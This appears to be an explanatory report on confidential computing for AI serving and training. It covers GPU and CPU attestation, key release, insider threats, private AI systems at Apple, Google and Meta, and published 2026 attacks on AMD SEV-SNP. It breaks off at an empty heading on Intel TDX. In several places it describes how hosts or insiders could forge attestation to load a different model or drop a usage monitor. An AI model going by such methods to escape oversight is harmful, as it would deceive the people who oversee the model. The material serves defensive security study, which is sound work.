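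Gu, Valdez and colleagues explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that each confidential virtual machine gets its own temporary encryption key. An engine on the processor chip encrypts data going to the memory modules and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor does not have the key, so an administrator who copies the virtual machine's memory should get only unreadable data.

Encryption alone would still let the host corrupt that memory or replace part of it with an older encrypted copy, so the processor also restricts the host's access to it. AMD's chips keep a table of who owns each page, a small block of memory, and stop the host from writing to pages that belong to a confidential virtual machine. Intel puts its own small program, the TDX module, between the hypervisor and the virtual machines, and the hypervisor has to go through it to add or remove a page.

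A virtual machine also marks some memory pages as shared so that it can exchange data with disks and network cards, which the design treats as untrusted. The host can read and change anything in these pages, so the software inside the virtual machine must encrypt data before putting it there.

The host also supplies the files from which the virtual machine starts, and an administrator could alter them. To expose this, the hardware or the chip maker's software takes a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of what loads at start-up. A changed measurement lets somebody else find out that the software is different, but it does not stop the virtual machine from running.

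The hardware signs an attestation report containing a measurement of the loaded software, the chip's firmware version and some security settings. The signing key traces back to a certificate from AMD or Intel, so the recipient can check that a real chip produced the report. The recipient also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the report, which prevents the host from reusing an old one.

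Suppose a developer prepares a virtual machine with the measurement 9f3c. A cloud administrator adds a program that copies the weights, then starts the altered version. The altered machine runs, but its attestation report contains the measurement 41d8. If the administrator changes the report to 9f3c, the signature no longer matches. The developer's key server does not send the key that decrypts the weights if the measurement is wrong or the signature is invalid.

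### Extending the protection to the GPU

Most of the arithmetic in an AI model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), outside the protection of AMD's and Intel's CPUs. A disk can store data that the CPU has already encrypted, but a GPU needs the decrypted weights to do its calculations. Nvidia introduced the first commercial GPU with confidential computing in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This feature works only with a CPU that supports confidential virtual machines.

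Nvidia has published little about the internal design. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, pieced much of it together by monitoring the open-source part of the H100's driver and comparing what they saw with Nvidia's patents and talks.

The protection starts in the factory, where Nvidia burns a unique private key into each chip's fuses. According to the Nvidia white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. At each full reset, the GPU uses its fused secret and measurements of its firmware to create a second key for signing its attestation reports. A chain of certificates connects this key to Nvidia.

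When the GPU starts, a small security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, and that firmware checks the piece after it. This should stop an administrator from installing home-made firmware, but an old version with a known flaw would still have a valid signature. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, gives this as a reason to check the firmware version through attestation as well.

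The driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, then sets up an authenticated session with the GPU. The two exchange values that let each calculate the same secret, but the host relaying the messages cannot calculate it. A host that impersonated the GPU would fail attestation because it lacks the fused key. On an H100 with eight copying channels, the driver and GPU derive 44 keys from the shared secret, with six for messages to and from the GPU's control processor, six for commands to its security processor, and 32 for bulk data.

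The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory directly. To send weights to the GPU, the driver encrypts them and puts them in a bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory. Results return the same way. Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so a message that the host records and sends again will fail the check.

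Inside an H100, the weights are unencrypted. The GPU's memory sits in the same sealed package as the processor, and Nertney considers it safe against common physical tools. A firewall, rather than encryption, keeps the host from accessing it. According to Gu and colleagues, the protected region can cover around 90% of the memory, and the GPU erases this region before moving to another customer. One of Nvidia's current cards, the RTX PRO 6000, has memory outside the package and encrypts the traffic to it, according to Nvidia's release notes (2025).

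The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Gu and colleagues tested this on an H100 by reading a 16-megabyte block of registers from the host, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. With it on, 1,042 reads did, or 0.02%. Nvidia has not documented all of the registers that remain readable, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether they matter.

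The server's management controller is another possible way in, because it can normally update a GPU's firmware and read its performance data. Nertney says the H100 closes every path from the controller to customer data and leaves it only general information about the card's health.

### One request, from attestation to reply

A developer rents a Blackwell server with eight GPUs to serve a 397-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter. The cloud provider's administrator has root access to the host.

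The administrator creates a confidential virtual machine, assigns the GPUs to it and switches them to confidential mode. At this stage the administrator can see the whole configuration and read the start-up files, so the developer must not put secrets in those files. The administrator could also choose the wrong setting, such as Nvidia's mode for developers, which reopens the performance counters, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

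The virtual machine now requests a signed report from each GPU. A verifier checks the certificates, checks with Nvidia whether any have been revoked, and compares up to 64 measurements with the reference values for that firmware and driver. The verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, in case somebody has tampered with the one in the driver. The administrator can read these messages, which contain nothing secret, or block them and stop the service from starting.

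The next step is key release. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how an attestation service checks the GPU's evidence together with the processor's. If the result meets the developer's policy, a key server sends the key that decrypts the model into the virtual machine's protected memory. The administrator can see that an exchange happened and how long it lasted, but can't see the key. The policy matters as much as the cryptography, because whoever decides which measurements to accept also decides which software gets the weights.

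The virtual machine then fetches the model from storage, decrypts it, and encrypts it again before sending it through the bounce buffer. The administrator sees an encrypted file of about 397 gigabytes and can estimate the number of parameters from its size. The administrator could also copy the file, but it would be useless without the key.

Users send questions over an encrypted internet connection. If a question is decrypted only inside the confidential virtual machine, the host's administrator sees the sender's network address, the time and the approximate length of the message. Many services decrypt requests earlier, on a machine that distributes traffic among servers. Its administrators could read the question unless that machine is protected in the same way.

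Encrypted data and commands pass through shared memory while the model generates its answer. Gu and colleagues examined six routes between the virtual machine and an H100 and found that some of the surrounding information was unencrypted. A host could tell from command headers which kinds of operation were under way. Large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so the host could infer something about their size from timing. It could also see when the GPU was erasing memory.

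The host could change some of the exposed fields as well as read them. Gu and colleagues concluded that a host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop certain commands, which they called a partial loss of integrity. They did not report reading any weights or user data this way. Although they found no problems on other routes, those results don't cover CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source software that handles most of the model data, because they could not inspect it. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

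Finally, the virtual machine encrypts the reply and sends it to the user. The administrator can see the reply's length and, if the service sends it a few words at a time, the size and timing of each piece.

An engineer with root inside the confidential virtual machine can read everything in it, because the hardware protects it only from the outside. The attestation report describes the software at start-up, and Nvidia says that attestation is typically a one-time event. An engineer who logs in later could change the program without changing that report. To keep its own staff out, the developer has to build the virtual machine without an administrator login and refuse to release the key to any version that has one.

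### What the vendors claim and what they exclude

Nertney's white paper divides threats into those the H100's design is meant to stop and those outside its scope. The table lists these claims next to the limits that Nvidia or Gu and colleagues have described.

| Threat | What Nvidia says the design prevents | Exclusions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Host software | Reading or altering code and data in the confidential virtual machine; replaying old messages; returning to older software | The virtual machine's own software must be trustworthy |
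| Traffic between chips | Reading or altering data on the link between processor and GPU | Hopper's eight-GPU mode does not encrypt traffic between GPUs |
| Denial of service | Exposure of data when a virtual machine stops, because its keys are erased | Excluded: the host can cut off power, the network or the GPU |
| Side channels | Access to customer data through the management controller and debugging port; use of performance counters | The size and timing of some transfers remain visible |
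| Physical attacks | "Basic" attacks, such as interposers on the GPU link or on main memory | "Sophisticated" attacks, such as opening the GPU package to probe its memory |

Nertney's claim about main memory depends on AMD's and Intel's encryption. Researchers have since attacked that encryption with interposers, which are small circuits placed between a processor and its memory, or on another connection, to observe or alter the traffic.

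A side channel is an indirect source of information, such as how long an operation takes. Nertney uses the term mainly for management and debugging interfaces and says that encrypting commands prevents side-channel attacks on user data. Gu and colleagues measured timing differences that make this claim look too strong, although it is unclear how much an attacker could learn from them.

According to Gu and colleagues, AMD's and Intel's designs both treat the hypervisor, the administrator and attached devices as possible attackers, and neither guarantees that the service will stay available. Both have needed repeated firmware updates because researchers keep finding flaws that let the host break the isolation.

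Excluding denial of service is reasonable because a chip cannot prevent someone from cutting its power. As a result, confidential computing can make a model harder to steal or alter from the host, but not harder to stop or delete.

A released product can also lack protections that its vendor announced. In a 2023 paper, Nertney wrote that GPUs would encrypt the data they sent each other over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The eight-GPU mode that Nvidia later released for Hopper leaves that traffic unencrypted. Gu and colleagues attribute this to performance, citing an Nvidia presentation.

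### One GPU, eight GPUs and whole racks

A large model often does not fit on a single GPU. The H100s that Gu and colleagues used had 80 gigabytes of memory each. The 397-gigabyte model in the example would need at least five of them, and five would leave almost no space for anything else, so in practice a developer would use an eight-GPU server.

| Generation | One GPU | Eight GPUs | Whole rack |
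|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | Yes, but without encryption between GPUs | No |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Yes, with encryption between GPUs | No |
| Rubin | General claim of support | General claim of support | Yes, according to Nvidia: 72 GPUs and 36 processors |

Hopper's eight-GPU mode, called Protected PCIe, assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them to one confidential virtual machine. Traffic on the links between the GPUs is not encrypted, but the links and switches are inside the server, so a remote administrator cannot simply attach a probe to them. The lack of encryption matters more against a technician with access to the hardware.

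In August 2025, this mode also could not change its encryption keys while running, according to the 2025 release notes, so customers had to shut down the virtual machine and start a new one to get fresh keys. Until they did, an attacker with root on the host could record a growing amount of data encrypted with the same key and try to break the encryption. That would be very difficult with modern encryption, but systems normally replace keys to avoid this buildup.

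At that time, Blackwell supported only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, and Nvidia's performance article says the B200 and B300 support up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption. A reply in Nvidia's forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* says Blackwell has dedicated encryption circuits in the links, which run at nearly full speed.

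Nvidia claims that Rubin, its newest generation, has the first TEE to cover a whole rack. Its product page describes 72 GPUs, 36 processors and the links between them as a single security domain. A trade report, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, says the system encrypts data on its high-speed links. It also lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud among the providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing. These claims come mostly from Nvidia. Gu and colleagues tested one H100 at a time, so their results may not apply to a rack of newer chips.

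### The cost in speed

Nvidia measured how much confidential computing slows a served model. It ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on a B300 server with Intel TDX, and compared the results with those from the same kind of virtual machine with the protection turned off. Nvidia's article is undated, but the test used a driver that Nvidia released for Linux on 28 April 2026.

Throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, fell by between 1.0% and 7.5% in tests at seven levels of demand, from four simultaneous requests to 256. The loss averaged 4.9% across those levels with prompts of 1,024 tokens and 2.8% with prompts of 8,192 tokens. With the largest loss, an operator would need about 8% more GPUs to handle the same load, since 1 / (1 − 0.075) ≈ 1.08.

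Nvidia promises 98% of normal performance in its article's headline. Most of the tested settings in the article's table fell short of that, though the losses were still small. The comparison also leaves out any slowdown from using a virtual machine in the first place, which would matter to a developer who now runs models directly on the hardware. Nvidia's tests included changes to the serving software that reduce the overhead, so an operator with older software might lose more. The article lists the wait for the first token among its measurements but gives no results for it.

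The losses are small because a served model moves little data after it has loaded. In 2023, Nertney put the speed of encrypted transfers between processor and GPU at about 4 gigabytes a second. At that rate, 397 gigabytes of weights would take about 100 seconds to load, but this happens only when the service starts. A prompt of 8,192 tokens, at four bytes each, is about 33 kilobytes and would cross in roughly eight millionths of a second. Calculations inside the GPU run at full speed because its memory is unencrypted.

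Nvidia attributes most of the remaining slowdown in serving to the extra work of securely launching each task on the GPU. Larger batches are slowed less because the GPU does more calculation per launch.

### Serving and training

Confidential computing suits serving fairly well. One copy of a model often fits on a single server, and the serving software can stay the same for weeks. A developer can approve one measurement of that software and release the key to every server whose software matches, with a performance loss of a few per cent. If the isolation holds, this would address much of the risk from cloud staff who run the hosts.

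Training is harder to protect because a large run uses thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results. A run on 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 eight-GPU servers or 139 Rubin racks. Each server or rack has its own protected area, and data has to cross an ordinary network to get from one area to another.

Large clusters speed up this exchange with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read from a GPU's memory without involving the processor. Confidential computing is meant to stop outside devices from accessing protected memory, and the 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with it. Without GPUDirect RDMA, each result must go through the bounce buffer to the processor, which encrypts it again for the network.

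Suppose each GPU has to send 10 gigabytes to other servers at every training step. A 400-gigabit network link, a common speed in such clusters, could carry that in 0.2 seconds. At Nertney's 4 gigabytes a second, moving the data through the bounce buffer alone would take 2.5 seconds, and the GPU might be idle for much of that time. The actual slowdown would depend on how well the software overlaps communication with calculation. Encryption has also become faster since 2023, which is why Nvidia recommends a newer version of the encryption library OpenSSL. Even so, the small losses in the serving test are not a reliable guide to the losses in a training run.

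AMD, Intel and Nvidia are working on Trusted I/O, a replacement for bounce buffers. A confidential virtual machine would check a device's attestation and then let the device access private memory directly, over an encrypted connection. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained its first support for such encrypted connections in February 2026, while Nvidia's driver release 590 still used bounce buffers for Hopper and Blackwell.

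Training software also changes more often than serving software. Engineers fix bugs, adjust settings and restart failed jobs, and each new version of the measured software needs approval before it can receive a key. Engineers also use profiling tools to diagnose slow runs, but full confidential mode turns off the GPU counters that many of these tools rely on. If a developer gives its engineers root inside the virtual machines to speed up their work, they also get access to the weights.

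Nvidia makes this compromise in its product for AI companies. Under "Confidential Bare-Metal", the developer runs and verifies a dedicated system itself, and only the infrastructure provider is outside the protected area. That could stop a cloud administrator from copying a checkpoint out of memory, but it would not have stopped Wang, the Beijing engineer who deleted his own company's data, because he worked for the owner of the cluster and didn't need to read the files to destroy them.

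## Who decides which software the isolated hardware will trust?

Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who rent servers from a company they do not fully trust. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for Nvidia's GPUs, a malicious cloud administrator may attack the code and data in a customer's virtual machine. The threat model assumes that the customer's own staff are trustworthy. When the customer is an AI developer, those staff include the engineers who could do the most harm to its models.

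*Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) divides the work of running such a system among five roles, from configuring the hardware to using the software in the virtual machine. In one example, a cloud provider sets up the virtual machine and the tenant then takes over. A developer with its own data centre may fill all five roles, in which case the hardware separates some of its employees from others. *OpenPcc* (2026) warns that a provider that runs its own servers can ordinarily read every user's request, because it controls both the hardware and the software.

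Researchers knew about this gap early. Microsoft's *Confidential Computing* (2024), a set of research slides, covered protecting users' data from the tenant as well as the cloud provider. It also listed how to track attested code as a subject of ongoing research.

### The same server and two insiders

An attestation report identifies the software that a genuine chip loaded. For example, a report containing the measurement 9f3c shows that the chip loaded the program with that fingerprint. Somebody still has to read the program beforehand and decide whether it is safe.

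Suppose a developer serves a model from a confidential virtual machine in a rented data centre, and the developer's key server releases keys only to software with the measurement 9f3c. A cloud technician with root on the host wants the weights. If the hardware works as intended, the technician can read only encrypted memory, and an altered version of the software, which measures 41d8, gets no key. The technician has no account on the key server and cannot add 41d8 to the list of accepted measurements.

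Now suppose an engineer at the developer has permission to edit the list. The engineer prepares a version of the software that also saves a copy of the decrypted weights, and adds its measurement, c6e0, to the list. The chip signs an accurate report, the key server finds a match, and the software decrypts the weights and saves a copy. Every hardware protection has worked correctly. The engineer could use the same permission to approve a version that loads a different model or leaves out a usage monitor.

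Several other people could get a harmful version accepted.

| Person | What they could do | What the key server receives | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Add harmful code that reviewers miss | The approved measurement | Inspection of the source code |
| Build engineer | Alter the program while turning source code into a finished file | The approved measurement | Reproducible builds |
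| Release signer | Sign a version that nobody has reviewed | A version with a valid signature | Several signatures |
| Editor of the accepted list | Add the measurement of another version | A measurement on the list | Several signatures and a public log |
| Owner of the key-release policy | Drop a requirement, such as up-to-date firmware | A report that meets the weakened policy | Several signatures for policy changes |

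An insider may also be able to steal the weights without going through the protected machine. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes encrypting and signing the weights before distribution, so that they are unusable until they reach an attested machine. This protects the distributed copy but not an unencrypted checkpoint in the training cluster. An administrator who can take the decryption key from the key server also doesn't need control of the list of trusted software.

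### Four remedies and the trust they need

Compiling the same source code twice often produces slightly different files, because the tools insert details such as the time and folder names. The files then have different measurements. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone with the source code can build the program and check that its measurement matches the one the servers report. If it doesn't, somebody may have changed the program after the reviewers read its source code.

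The check works only for people who can get the source code, and someone still has to read it carefully. A tampered compiler could also insert the same hidden change into the builds of everyone who uses it. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit of Meta's private AI system by the security company Trail of Bits, listed the lack of reproducible virtual machine images as a high-severity problem because it hindered outside review.

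Requiring several signatures would have stopped the engineer from adding c6e0 alone. A company might give signing keys to five people and require any three of them to approve each release. Two dishonest signers could not approve a release by themselves, and the company could still release software while two signers were away. The same rule has to cover changes to the accepted list, the key-release policy and the rule itself, or one administrator could lower the requirement from three signatures to one.

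Signers also need a way to check what they are signing. With a reproducible build, each can calculate the measurement on a separate computer. They could still all follow an improper order from the same executive, so giving at least one key to someone outside the company would help.

A public log lists the measurement of every approved software version. Users' devices refuse to send data to any server whose software is not on the log. The engineer could still log c6e0 and have it accepted, but the entry would leave public evidence. The log therefore deters tampering more than it prevents it, and it deters tampering only if somebody examines new entries.

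Researchers may have to wait to examine the software. Apple promises to publish it within 90 days of logging its measurement, or sooner if the relevant updates are already available. If an insider got a harmful version logged on 1 March, researchers could see a new measurement that day but might not get the software until 30 May.

Outsiders also have to trust whoever keeps the log. Many logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of linked hashes that lets outsiders check that nobody has removed or altered an earlier entry. Meta's log, kept by the internet company Cloudflare, is simpler, and Trail of Bits noted that it relies on one central party being honest. If Cloudflare and Meta worked together, they could sign an entry without showing it to researchers.

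Outside audits can find problems that the other remedies miss, but each audit covers a system at only one point in time, and auditors depend on the company for access and explanations. A company can also permanently hand part of the routine checking to an outside party. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product in which an Intel service examines the attestation evidence instead of the operator. This makes it harder for the operator to fake a successful check, but somebody still has to decide which software is acceptable.

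### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple, Google and Meta now use private AI systems to process requests that are too demanding for a phone. The companies built these systems mainly to protect users' data, including from their own administrators.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that run on Apple chips and have no remote login or debugging tools. Staff receive only a fixed set of logs and performance figures, even during an outage. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly logged software can read it. Apple also sends requests through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address and makes it harder for an insider to route a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

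Apple publishes the compiled programs for every production release, but only some of the source code. According to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024), researchers can use Apple's tools to check the log and run a release on a Mac. This is unusually open for a commercial AI service.

Apple still signs all the code, so a group of employees who can approve a release could approve one that copies users' requests, though they would have to log it and eventually publish it. Apple also writes the iPhone software that checks the log, so users have to trust Apple's release process for phones as well as for servers.

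Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel's confidential virtual machines. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple alone approves the software there, so Google's staff are in much the same position as the cloud technician in the example. To keep them out, Apple supplements the chips' protections by applying its inspection and no-login rules to the host's software, keeping a permanent record of the hardware, and requiring evidence from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

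### Google's Private AI Compute

Google first used its system for Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and for summaries in its Recorder app, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. Google hired the consultancy NCC Group to review the design. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, by the consultants Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), describes the design's goal as keeping users' data from a rogue administrator, even one who controls the hypervisor on any number of servers.

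Borg Prime, the system that manages all computing tasks in Google's network, approves each server by checking its attestation and issuing it a temporary token. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software, and a separate Google system uses the matching private key only for a server with a valid token. The phone relies on Google's internal check and does not compare the server's measurement with a public log.

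No single insider should be able to change Borg Prime enough to approve a harmful server. Google as an organisation could, and Anderson and colleagues consider that unavoidable because Google makes the AI chips, which need unencrypted data. Cryptographic methods that avoid this need can so far handle only tasks millions to billions of times smaller than running a modern AI model. The argument is convincing for the hardware, but Google could let outsiders inspect the software it approves, as Apple does, without solving the encryption problem.

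Google publishes fingerprints of its server programs, but at the time of the review only people with access to its internal systems could trace them to the source code. The verification instructions did not explain how to recognise a legitimate signing key, so a check could pass with the wrong one. It was also unclear whether the log covered every configuration file that affected security. An insider might be able to change a setting in such a file without changing the program's fingerprint.

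The consultants' 100-person-day project did not cover the underlying AMD platform. They lacked permission to examine crashed programs directly, so Google demonstrated that part over a shared screen. Google said it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the software.

### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp uses Private Processing for tasks such as summarising messages. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) includes malicious insiders among the likely attackers. It considers an employee who tampers with the source code or the build system. It says that Meta builds the software in restricted environments where several people must review changes.

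The WhatsApp app checks the server's measurement against the Cloudflare log before it sends any messages. Meta also logs fingerprints of its models and system prompts, though it keeps the files private. If an employee changed a prompt, as happened with xAI's Grok, the new version would need its own log entry. Researchers could see that something had changed but could not read the new instructions.

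Meta can withdraw a harmful version by adding it to a revocation list. It publishes this list every three hours, but each signed copy stays valid for 24 hours, so a host that kept supplying an old copy of the list might keep a withdrawn version in use for up to a day.

Some information also leaves the protected system by design. When an answer needs a web search, the model sends up to five short, unencrypted queries to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward them to a search company. Meta says it doesn't link these queries to the user, who can turn web search off.

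Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Inference before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The virtual machines running the models did not check the GPUs' attestation, the software did not properly enforce the log's separate categories, and someone could compromise a virtual machine by changing settings passed to it from outside. According to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the serious flaws could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. Trail of Bits also describes how Meta fixed the problems it discusses, and the current white paper includes checks on the GPUs and log categories.

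NCC Group (2025) separately reviewed the security and privacy of WhatsApp's message summaries. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 21 issues in that report and 49 across both reports. Meta had chosen suitable hardware and a sensible overall design, but it took outside specialists to find several ways around them.

### Anthropic's proposal

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) covers both model weights and users' data. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, says the paper sets out design principles and security considerations. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as research, and *OpenPcc* calls it a "high-level design", so the paper is not evidence that Anthropic serves Claude this way.

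| System | Users' data | Weights | Integrity of the model | Who approves the software | In use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Main purpose | Not a stated goal | Protects approved model files from changes on the server | Apple | Yes |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Main purpose | Not a stated goal | Checks the software that runs the model | Google, through Borg Prime | Yes |
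| Meta's Private Processing | Main purpose | Not a stated goal | Checks models and prompts against logged fingerprints | Meta; Cloudflare logs the approvals | Yes |
| Anthropic's proposal | Stated goal | Stated goal | Not a stated goal | Would depend on the system built | Published as research |

### Protecting a company's weights from its own staff

The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that these systems could protect weights as well as users' requests, because a thief would have to break the same defences to get either. This is largely true of a thief who attacks from the host, but less true of an engineer who can approve new software.

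In a system that protects users' messages, each message starts on a phone outside the company, and the phone can withhold it from software that isn't on a public log. Model weights start inside the company, which also runs the key server and decides which software the server will accept. Unless the company gives somebody else control over that decision, nobody outside it can block the release of the weights.

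A developer could ask an independent organisation to hold part of the decryption key and release it only for software that the organisation's own specialists had checked. An engineer who added c6e0 to the company's list would still lack that part of the key. The organisation would need access to confidential source code and enough staff to review frequent updates, and its delays could hold up urgent repairs. The developer would also have to encrypt or delete every other copy of the weights, including old checkpoints.

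Even this would not establish that the approved model is sound. If somebody had planted a backdoor during training, the company and the outside organisation could both approve the file in good faith.

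## Can software attacks from the host break the isolation?

Software attacks from the host can break the isolation on servers that lack the latest fixes. In 2026 researchers published four ways for someone who controls a host's software to read or alter a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors, and reviewers found flaws with similar effects in Intel's. Unlike TEE.fail and other attacks that use an interposer, these need no physical access. An administrator with root on the host, whom the isolation is meant to keep out, could attempt most of them.

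### Four attacks on AMD processors

AMD's isolation, SEV-SNP, depends on a small, separate security processor that runs AMD's firmware on the same chip as the main processor cores. It sets up the table that records who owns each page of memory, and it produces the attestation reports. Three of the four attacks interfere with this processor, and the fourth, StackWarp, with the main cores.

A modern core can run two threads of work at once, so the host may be using one while a customer's virtual machine uses the other. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, showed that the host can use its thread to change what happens in the customer's, which SEV-SNP's design assumes is impossible. The researchers found an undocumented setting for the circuit that tracks a program's stack, the area of memory where the program keeps temporary values and its place in unfinished tasks. By changing the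 setting, a malicious host can shift the virtual machine's position in the stack by up to 640 bytes, so that a program reads the wrong value or resumes in the wrong place.

Zhang and colleagues used this to recover a private encryption key from one faulty signature, log in without the password, gain root inside the virtual machine and run their own code in its kernel, the core of the operating system. Root access inside the virtual machine would be enough to copy a model's decrypted weights. The researchers describe the shift as deterministic, meaning they could choose and repeat it. All eight processors they tested had the underlying fault, though several were desktop or laptop chips without SEV-SNP.

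Fabricked breaks a different assumption, that the security processor's writes to memory arrive there. These writes travel over the chip's internal network, and the server's start-up firmware configures part of that network. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that malicious firmware could leave the network open to later changes. The hypervisor could then divert the security processor's writes, so the ownership table never received its protective settings.

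One attack turned on debug mode in a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. Debug mode lets the host decrypt and change any of the machine's memory, and customers normally refuse to use a machine that has it on. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, but the virtual machine could not detect failures, so an attacker could try again. In 1,006 trials, success took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. A second attack, which forged the attestation report, worked every time.

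Fabricked requires control of the start-up firmware as well as the hypervisor. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which might stop a lone administrator. But SEV-SNP doesn't rely on that check, because AMD's threat model treats the motherboard maker as a possible attacker. Schlüter and colleagues also point out that cloud providers often have their own custom boards.

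The attack in *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) requires control of only the hypervisor. The security processor can change settings all over the chip, including some that the host must never touch. *BreakFAST* redirected the security processor's writes, which were meant for ordinary memory, so that they changed those settings instead. This is a confused deputy attack, in which a trusted component misuses its authority on an attacker's behalf. The attack forged attestation reports and turned on debug mode with a 100% success rate.

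*STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack that exploits caches, the small, fast memories in which processor cores keep recent data. The hardware normally ensures that the cores and the security processor use the same version of the data, but the hypervisor could switch this off for the security processor. The security processor then worked with out-of-date data, and its own writes were later overwritten. Schlüter and Shinde turned on debug mode in a fully attested virtual machine every time they tried. They could also make the virtual machine lose the random numbers that its operating system had just generated, which programs use to create encryption keys.

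The last three attacks come from the same group at ETH Zurich and have a common cause. According to the group's *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, AMD designed the internal network for servers whose firmware and hypervisor were trustworthy. Under confidential computing, both are treated as possible attackers, but they could still reconfigure the network. The group also considers the network too complex to test exhaustively, so more flaws of this kind seem likely. An earlier attack, *RMPocalypse* (2025), defeated SEV-SNP on every generation of AMD processor that supports it.

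The table describes the four attacks. A CVE number identifies a publicly known security flaw, and the severity scores run from 0 to 10.

| Attack | Access needed | Processors tested | CVE number | AMD's score | Reported to AMD | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with two threads per core | Eight models, Zen 1 to Zen 5 | CVE-2025-29943 | 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the version of the scale | 24 March 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
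| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | CVE-2025-54510 | 5.9 | 3 August 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 (Zen 4), EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972 | 5.9 and 8.5 | 26 September 2025 | 12 May 2026 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 (Zen 4), EPYC 9135 (Zen 5) | CVE-2025-54509 | 4.0 | September 2025 | 9 June 2026 |

AMD acknowledged all four attacks and released fixes, but its severity scores look low given what the attacks achieved. The score in AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* includes no loss of confidentiality, although Zhang and colleagues had recovered a private key. The score for Fabricked in AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also includes only a loss of integrity, whereas Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe a loss of both confidentiality and integrity.

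The disagreement about Staleus is sharper. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes an attack that depends on precise timing, while Schlüter and Shinde report that theirs always works. AMD was responding to a paper with a different title, and its summary mentions lost data but not debug mode, so the two sides may partly be describing different versions of the research. AMD (2026) took BreakFAST more seriously, rating the severity of one of its two flaws at 8.5 and accepting that an attacker might be able to run code on the security processor itself.

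The scoring system also lowers a flaw's score when an attacker needs administrator privileges. That makes sense for most software, whose owner trusts the administrator, but it makes the scores a poor guide to flaws in a product that customers buy to protect themselves from administrators.

### Why a forged attestation is worse than leaked data

In the earlier example, the cloud administrator's altered software measured 41d8 instead of the approved 9f3c, so the developer's key server sent no key. On a server vulnerable to Fabricked, the administrator could start the altered version and replace its stored measurement with 9f3c just before the virtual machine asked for a report. The security processor would then sign a report containing 9f3c, and the key server would send the key because the signature was valid and the measurement was approved.

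A flaw that only leaks memory exposes whatever is in the machine at the time. An administrator who can forge attestation, however, can get the key to every model that the developer later sends to that server. The developer relies on attestation to detect a compromised server, and its records will show a successful check each time, so it won't know that it needs to respond.

Besides threatening secrecy, a forged report could hide changes to what the system is running. The administrator could load a different model or leave out a usage monitor, and the users, auditors or regulators who rely on the report would still receive the approved measurement.

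Turning on debug mode after attestation has much the same effect. The report was accurate when the chip signed it, and a virtual machine normally proves its identity only at the start, so nobody learns of the change.

### Flaws in Intel's TDX

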